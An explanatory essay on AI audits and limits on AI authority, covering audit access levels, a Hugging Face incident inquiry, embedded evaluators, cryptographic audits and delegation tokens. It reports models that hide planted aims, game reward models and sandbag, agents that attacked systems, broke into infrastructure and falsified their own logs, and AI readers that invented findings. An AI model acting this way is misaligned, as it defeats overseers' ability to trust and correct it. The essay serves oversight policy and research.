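A right to inspect an AI model can grant different levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour, and the calculations it performs as it produces an answer. "Outside-the-box" access covers material beyond the model itself, such as the training data, the code, the company's internal test results and explanations from its staff.

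Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are a poor basis for an audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so a model can pass thousands of tests and still fail on an input nobody thought of. With the weights, an auditor can use the model's calculations to search for inputs that defeat its safeguards. The auditor can also briefly retrain a copy to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed absent comes back. Giving outsiders the weights increases the risk of a leak. To address this, Casper and colleagues say a company can run the auditor's tests on its own computers and return the results, or provide a supervised room, as firms in other industries do with sensitive material.

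The best-known test of whether access makes a difference is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked teams of researchers to find it. The aim, in effect, was to give answers that reward models would score highly, whether or not the answers were good. Reward models are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of the quirks, and it went on to exploit others that this training had left out. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit its aim when asked.

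Four teams then had three days to investigate. They knew that something might be wrong with the model but not what. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the aim.

| Teams | Access | Found the hidden aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Queries, weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Queries only | No |

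The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only four teams, and the one with less access may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. The data contained the invented documents, so a team that searched it for the right subject could read about the chocolate. A real developer's data might not contain such an explanation of what its model had learned.

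Later experiments complicate the case for white-box access. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, describes an AI agent that attempted the same investigation. It found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) used 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret political loyalties. An AI investigator did best with tools that only query the model, particularly those that use a second model to generate varied questions. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well in isolation did not help the investigator much.

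The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could recognise models pretending to be less capable than they were. They could not do so reliably, even with access to the models' internals. Some methods that used this access looked promising but also raised false alarms. Retraining a model on correct answers was better at revealing its hidden abilities, but for that an auditor needs either the model's weights or a company willing to do the retraining.

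These experiments suggest that inspectors should have broad access, but that we shouldn't expect too much from it. Nobody can know in advance whether the key evidence will be in a model's answers, its weights, its training documents or an employee's memory. Article 92 of the AI Act is broad enough to support most of the technical methods, if the Commission is willing to insist on them. The Illinois law gives the auditor access to documents but doesn't mention testing the model, so a developer could argue that checking compliance doesn't require querying the model or examining its weights. Legal discovery works best for obtaining documents and testimony from staff.

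### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required AI audits for much longer than Illinois. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have examined the software for bias within the previous year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

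The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met its duty under this law and can keep using the software. A rejected candidate might still use the figure in a discrimination case.

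Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports (fewer than 5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices (just over 3 per cent).

Despite the low numbers, the other employers may have been complying with the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does, and one that concludes it doesn't does not have to publish anything. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because applicants who find nothing on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer decided the law didn't apply or ignored it.

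The city's enforcement agency could have asked them, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the agency had received only two complaints in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring software did not reach the right agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

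Applicants could hardly have been expected to complain more, because they don't know that software was involved in a rejection unless the employer discloses it, and the employers most worth complaining about don't disclose it. The chance of an inspection was therefore close to zero, so a larger fine would have made little difference.

Illinois avoids part of this problem. Its law covers a handful of well-known developers, defined by revenue and computing power, so a missing audit report will be easy to notice. A poor audit will be harder to spot, because the officials who would have to recognise it will be working from the redacted copy. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns, according to Jefferson Public Radio, that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

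## What can inspectors learn when the company sets the terms?

Within three weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry along with its findings, so readers can see how much the terms affected what the investigators found.

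On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such inquiries, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the agents' test had contributed to their misbehaviour.

METR's published list also included whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left these out, along with the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation. It covered only events up to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

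### Two days that became six

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and part of the message board the agents had used to communicate. Each transcript recorded one agent's reasoning and actions. The investigators asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts. They received a full copy of the message board late on the last day. In their first report to OpenAI, they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

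On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to continue with the data they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full set would take much longer to assemble. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to question its researchers and continue the analysis.

During the second visit, the team tested OpenAI's selection of transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the agents behind only three of them. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. The team could run this test only because it had a second record, the board, which OpenAI had not filtered in the same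 way.

OpenAI then invited them back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected this time with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. They learned only on this visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and even a complete record is weak evidence if its subject can alter it.

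Most of the published analysis comes from the third visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have been based on a minority of the activity. OpenAI deserves some credit for helping to show that its first selection was inadequate and then supplying a better one. But the investigators had no right to a second or third visit, and a company with more to hide could have refused further access after the first.

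### An OpenAI model reads the evidence

The investigators couldn't take the transcripts away, and many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Three people could not read that much in six days, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of it. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. OpenAI provided free use of the model, which METR estimated was worth about $400,000, and METR took no other payment. OpenAI eventually raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

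The AI readers wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators caught some serious errors in it. One reader left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the readers had lied.

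Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR had already said that the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. That is true, but the time available was one of the company's terms. With two months, the team could have checked far more by hand, and if it had been allowed to take the transcripts elsewhere, it might have had another company's model check the first model's work.

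Other gaps were harder to fill. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, which was unreleased, so the investigators could not query it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

### What the public got to read

OpenAI agreed to let the investigators publish the scope and terms of the inquiry, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They marked the paraphrases and stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The public report came out on 26 August with OpenAI's own account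 of the incident, which the investigators had not seen beforehand.

METR and Redwood accepted worse terms for another review at OpenAI that overlapped with this one. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers had deep access to code and documents and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

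Readers of the August report at least know where to be suspicious, unlike readers of the October summary, although the same two organisations reviewed the same company in some of the same weeks. OpenAI also said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

METR also discloses in a footnote that its investigators were conscious that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but readers still can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. METR takes no fee, so it didn't have the fear of losing one that Gujarat's auditors had, but it still had to worry about losing access.

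### Promises of employee-like access

In September the heads of the big AI companies began to promise inspectors more permanent access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge and spoke of "employee-like access".

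Evaluators quickly tried to pin down what that should mean. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, with full editorial control and no other significant business with it.
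2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board without going through its managers.
4. The company should not be able to retaliate for unflattering findings, whether by suing or by cutting off funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data can stay closed to them.

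The signatories accept a time-limited redaction process, with intellectual property as one of the grounds for redaction. This made the argument that followed possible, because a company can describe almost any detail of how it trains a model as intellectual property.

Anthropic and OpenAI initially wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, and still did as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working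 at another at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The distinction matters less if the company also decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

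### The October dismissals

During these talks, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three of the employees who had worked most closely with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According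 to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement that appears in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

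According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, partly in disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI's security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigation reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a model said to use a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to humans. The three deny breaking any rules.

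Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider tell who is right, and the two accounts are partly compatible. A company that suspected a leak to one of METR's investigators might well tell an employee that the problem was how he communicated with METR. If OpenAI is right, it enforced an ordinary rule about secrets. But the dismissals can harm later inspections whoever is right, because employees who don't know which conversations got their colleagues fired have good reason to say less to the next evaluator. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

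### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

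Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models from the evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when enough is at stake. The company set the categories for redaction in advance and has encouraged its staff to treat the evaluators like colleagues working on the same risks. METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

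Few other evaluators get such terms. METR is in the third and highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the second tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval and contest redactions. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore still stop its outside reviewer from publishing on one of the gravest risks it deals with. It says it will consider giving SecureBio better terms after the review.

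The evaluators' independence also varies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR accepts no funding from AI companies and is funded by donations and public money. Faculty, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Hardware, Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. It's hard to see how Faculty could meet the Forum's condition against other significant business.

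Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't end its examination by ending a contract.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms in the table come from announcements by OpenAI and the organisations. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes most of them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives that group's terms directly.

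| Assessor | Duration | Scope | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, team of six | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Employees OpenAI has approved; others only after involving OpenAI | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
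| METR | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet settled | Not stated | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Own report, subject to redactions, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
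| Goodfire | Not stated | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying models' internal workings | Works with OpenAI's researchers; terms not stated | Some findings as the work progresses; the main audience is OpenAI |

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Its team can request more access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve each team member.

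Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a rule like this could have kept much of METR's August report from the public. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also complain to the committee about access. It is useful for a body with some power over the company to have the full evidence, although the committee belongs to the organisation being assessed.

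Apollo has an unusual rule that it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee could tell Apollo about a hidden failure, and readers might learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip presented as fact, and Apollo can still use what employees say as a lead to follow in the data.

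METR can choose its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi rightly insists. Illinois will require that check from 2028. OpenAI has long seen outside assessment differently. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as a way to confirm claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, or to provide more evidence for them. Apollo's assignment is likewise to test four claims, such as that training did not reward subversion. Testing claims is worthwhile, but a company that chooses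 which claims to have tested can satisfy every assessor.

### Secrets that are also evidence

In response, OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it stresses that assessors will see source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also links the programme to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord.

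The point about standards is partly right, because no binding standard exists. But the Forum had published its five conditions two months earlier, and evaluators already use a standard called AEF-1 to report the conditions they work under. Transluce will use it in its OpenAI report. OpenAI could have adopted the Forum's conditions and explained any exceptions.

The companies have a stronger case on secrecy. An evaluator who learns how a leading model works has knowledge that competitors would pay for, and may later work for one of them. Some details could also help attackers. Even the Forum's signatories accept that companies may protect this information, so the disagreement is about who decides what stays secret and on what grounds.

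The conflict between secrecy and inspection is hard to resolve because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence an inspector needs. If Astra's reported design improves performance, for example, competitors would like to copy it. If it also makes the model's reasoning harder to read, it bears directly on one of Apollo's four claims, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. An assessor who can see the design but not describe it can publish a conclusion, and readers have to take it on trust.

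Critics think the restrictions go much further than secrecy requires. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said staff help outsiders find their blind spots. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what the assessors examine.

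Anthropic's terms are the best evidence for the critics. Anthropic has similar secrets and the same competitors, yet it gives METR nearly the same access as an employee, except for a few defined categories. OpenAI would need to explain why it can't do the same. It could answer that it has more reason to worry about leaks after the events of September, but an assessor who works on the premises with company hardware is easier to supervise than one who doesn't.

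### Answers without the secrets

Cryptography may offer a way around this problem by letting an auditor get an answer without seeing the material behind it. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but the company won't share the model's weights. She won't share her 5,000 test requests either, because the company could train the model to refuse only those.

The auditor and the company can use confidential computing to run the test on a processor that encrypts its working memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. First they agree on a testing program. The processor loads the program, computes its hash and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor checks that the hash matches the agreed program's, a step known as remote attestation, and then sends her requests encrypted. The company makes the same check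 before sending the model's weights, also encrypted. The program runs the test and releases one line, perhaps "4,812 of 5,000 refused".

The program can also release a hash of the weights, which identifies the model it tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and found a general way around them within six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute could not verify the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. If OpenAI's public servers attested to the model and safeguards they were running, the institute could at least tell whether these were the ones it had tested. It would still need time and permission to test the final version.

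A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job without special hardware. The company runs the test itself and produces a mathematical proof that a model with a particular hash gave particular answers. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. But the company sees her requests, so it has to commit to the hash before she sends them, and she can't safely use them again. Producing the proof also takes far more computation than running the model. That might be acceptable for a short test but would be impractical for a months-long training run.

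Both methods show that an agreed program ran on particular data, but not that it was the right data. A secure processor could have searched OpenAI's first 285 or so transcripts flawlessly and signed a result that was accurate for those transcripts but badly misleading about the attack. If OpenAI had already put all its transcripts into a Merkle tree, it could have proved that the search left none of them out, but not that the transcripts recorded everything the agents did.

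The auditor also has to know her question before she starts. METR's team substantially rewrote its report after each visit because new data raised questions that nobody had thought to ask. An AI reader inside the secure processor could explore more freely, since it could read the whole archive and release only its conclusions. But the investigators caught their AI readers' mistakes by checking the transcripts, which nobody outside the company could do under this arrangement.

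The hardware is another weakness. Researchers have extracted secret keys from supposedly secure processors, and physical access to the machine, which the AI company would normally have, makes this easier. Moving the machine to a neutral data centre would solve this, but the weights would then have to leave the building, which the company wanted to avoid. Each answer also reveals a little about the secret behind it, so the company would want to limit the number of questions, and the two sides would be negotiating over access again.

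These methods leave a company with only a weak excuse for claiming that secrecy prevents an independent result on a narrow test such as a refusal rate. They can't replace interviews with employees or show why managers overruled a warning. They also don't determine who may publish the result, because a contract can keep the figure of 96.2 per cent confidential however securely the processor calculated it.

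## How can a system's authority be limited in scope and time?

Limits on a system's authority apply even if nobody inspects the system. The usual starting point is least privilege, the rule that each user and program gets only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight principles for designing secure computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A payroll program that can read bank details but not change them can't redirect anyone's salary, even if an intruder takes it over or its code has a bug.

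Someone has to work out in advance which permissions a task needs. This is easy for a payroll program, which does the same thing every month, but harder for an AI agent, which chooses its steps as it goes. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They invited comments and offered no answer.

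### Lists and tickets

A computer can record permissions in two ways. An access list, like a guest list at a door, records who may use a file or service and what they may do. A capability is an unforgeable token that carries the permission itself, like a cinema ticket. The user holds the token, and the service checks it without consulting a list of names.

An owner can see who has access by reading the access list, and can end someone's access by deleting their name. But a user who wants an assistant to do one small job has to ask the owner for a new entry, and many people share their password instead. That defeats accountability as well as security. Saltzer and Schroeder call whoever receives an authorisation the "unit of accountability", and if three people and an agent use the same account, the log doesn't show which of them took an action.

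A capability is easier to pass on, and it can be limited to one job. This limit is useful for an AI agent that reads web pages, because a page may contain hidden instructions intended to hijack it. If the agent holds only a token for buying chairs, a hijacker can only buy chairs, rather than use all the authority that a broad entry on an access list would give the agent.

A thief can use a copied token. The worst case is the long-lived API key, a fixed string of characters that a program presents to an online service. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, usually gives access to the whole service, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs. A partial remedy is to tie the token to a separate secret key that the holder must prove it has, so that a thief can't use the token alone.

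Passing a permission on should only ever narrow it. Cryptography can enforce this with the same one-way step that protects old log entries when a machine erases its keys. The issuer uses a secret key, K, to compute a tag for the original ticket, and each later holder can add a restriction and compute a new tag from the old one:

T₀ = MAC(K, "buy office chairs")

T₁ = MAC(T₀, "at most €3,000")

T₂ = MAC(T₁, "before 15:00")

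A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove existing ones. In a macaroon with three lines, the first identifies the token and the other two restrict its use. The issuer computes a tag for the first line with a secret key K, so T₀ = MAC(K, line 1). Each later tag uses the previous tag as its key, so T₁ = MAC(T₀, line 2) and T₂ = MAC(T₁, line 3). MAC is a function that produces a short authentication tag, and its key can't feasibly be worked out from its output. Someone who receives the token with only T₂ can add a fourth line but can't remove the second or third, because that would require T₀ or T₁. The issuer, who knows K, recomputes the chain and checks every restriction.

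### Ana's chairs, with tokens

In the earlier example, Ana allowed €3,000 for office chairs, but her assistant's sub-agent spent €4,600. Even with a full log, she could have found out how this happened only after the supplier had accepted the order.

A token could have stopped the purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes how a user could issue one by building on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let a calendar service read someone's flight bookings without learning their airline password.

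Ana logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is, and registers the assistant there as her agent. She then types her request in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into formal rules, which she checks and corrects. South and colleagues want formal rules because people and models can interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently. They also want them because ordinary software can exactly enforce a list of permitted files or a spending cap.

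Next, Ana signs a delegation token. It refers to her identity and the assistant's, states the permission, and includes an expiry time and an address where a service can check whether she has revoked the token. At 13:45 the assistant starts the sub-agent, buyer-7f3, and gives it a narrower token.

| | Assistant's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Buy office chairs | Buy office chairs from two named suppliers |
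| Total amount | €3,000 | €2,800 |
| Valid | 13:00 to 15:00 | 13:45 to 14:30 |
| May pass it on | Yes | No |

At 14:02 the sub-agent tries to place the €4,600 order. The company's payment service checks the signatures, the time, the supplier and the amount, and refuses. It would also have refused if the assistant had written €5,000 into the second token, because Ana's limit of €3,000 still applies further down the chain. At 14:10 the sub-agent finds chairs for €2,750, and the payment goes through. The sub-agent's token expires at 14:30 and the assistant's at 15:00, so neither can be used by someone who finds it in a log that evening.

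However, narrowing each token doesn't limit total spending. The assistant could start two sub-agents and give each a token for €2,800. Both tokens are narrower than its own, but together they allow €5,600. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes to prevent this by reserving the money before issuing a credential that works for only one transaction. If the first sub-agent reserves €2,750 of Ana's €3,000, the second can reserve only €250, even if both ask at the same instant. Somebody then has to keep a central record of what is left, so the service can no longer rely on the token alone.

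The tokens also can't measure the quality of the chairs. South and colleagues concede that formal rules suit resources, such as files and money, better than open-ended tasks. But they argue that limits on resources hold even if someone tricks the model or it has aims of its own. An instruction in the prompt to stay within budget works only if the agent obeys it.

Most of the necessary standards exist, though some are still in development. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to ensure that authority shrinks as one agent delegates to another. NIST's own project is at an early stage. Its February paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of those comments and was still asking for more. ("SI" stands for super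 intelligence, which the page now uses in place of AI.) The first phase covers agents inside a company but leaves out those from untrusted outside sources, so Ana's employer would get guidance before the chair supplier did.

### A second person

Some actions are too dangerous for one person to authorise. With two-person approval, the system acts only after two people have agreed, so one dishonest or careless employee can't authorise the action alone. Saltzer and Schroeder include this idea among their principles as separation of privilege.

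Suppose one employee in a hundred would be willing to abuse a certain power. If using that power requires two approvers and the system picks them at random, the chance that both are willing to abuse it is about one in 10,000. But someone planning an abuse will look for a willing colleague, and a manager can pressure a subordinate. The second approver should therefore be someone the first neither chooses nor supervises. A second copy of the same AI model is a poor choice, because whatever fooled the first copy may well fool the second.

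The machine that performs an action also has to enforce the rule that limits it. xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's prompt, and by its own account an employee bypassed it. If the servers had refused to load any prompt without two valid signatures, the employee would have needed an accomplice or a way to change the servers. Changing the signature requirement should therefore also take two people.

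For smaller risks, it may be enough to make people pause before they gain access. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow first, which creates an opportunity for human judgement and discourages abuse. A hospital could ask staff to enter a reason before opening the file of a patient they aren't treating. Curious employees could enter a false reason, but it would be on record.

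### Why browsers ignore revocation

Revoking a stolen token should end its permission at once, before the token expires. This works only if the owner notices the theft, the issuer publishes the revocation, and whoever receives the token checks for it. Web certificates provide the best evidence on how often these conditions are met. A thief who steals a website's private key can impersonate the site until its certificate expires, unless the certificate authority revokes the certificate and visitors' browsers detect the revocation.

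A browser can check whether a certificate has been revoked by downloading the issuing authority's list of revoked certificates or by querying the authority about that one certificate. Either method may delay the page, and sometimes no answer comes, so the browser has to load the page anyway or refuse it. Users who can't open a page tend to blame the browser, especially if a rival browser opens it. Most browsers have therefore accepted the certificate, which engineers call a soft failure. This makes the check useless against many of the people it should stop, because an attacker on the same wireless network as the victim can block the authority's answer.

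Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) examined each step of this process in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. They used 74 scans of the internet from October 2013 to March 2015, which contained about 5 million valid website certificates. More than 8 per cent of the unexpired certificates had been revoked, most of them after Heartbleed, a software flaw made public in April 2014 that could expose servers' private keys. Before Heartbleed, the share was just over 1 per cent. Earlier research cited in the paper found that only about 13 per cent of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates did so within a month of the flaw's disclosure.

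The researchers then built 244 test cases and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. By default, no browser both checked every certificate and rejected those whose status it couldn't establish. Internet Explorer did the most checking, and no mobile browser they tested checked at all.

To check whether a certificate had been revoked, a browser could download the authority's list of revocations. This list was 51 kilobytes for the median certificate, and the largest was 76 megabytes. Asking the authority about a single certificate took less than a kilobyte, but revealed which site the user was visiting. A website could avoid both problems by attaching a recent, signed confirmation of its certificate's status, but only about 3 per cent of certificates came from servers that consistently did this. Google instead sent Chrome a list of revocations it had selected. The list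 contained about 41,000 of the 11.5 million revocations that Liu and colleagues collected, or roughly 0.35 per cent.

Site administrators argued that revoking certificates was pointless because browsers rarely checked whether a certificate had been revoked. Browser makers responded that administrators revoked too few certificates to make checking worthwhile.

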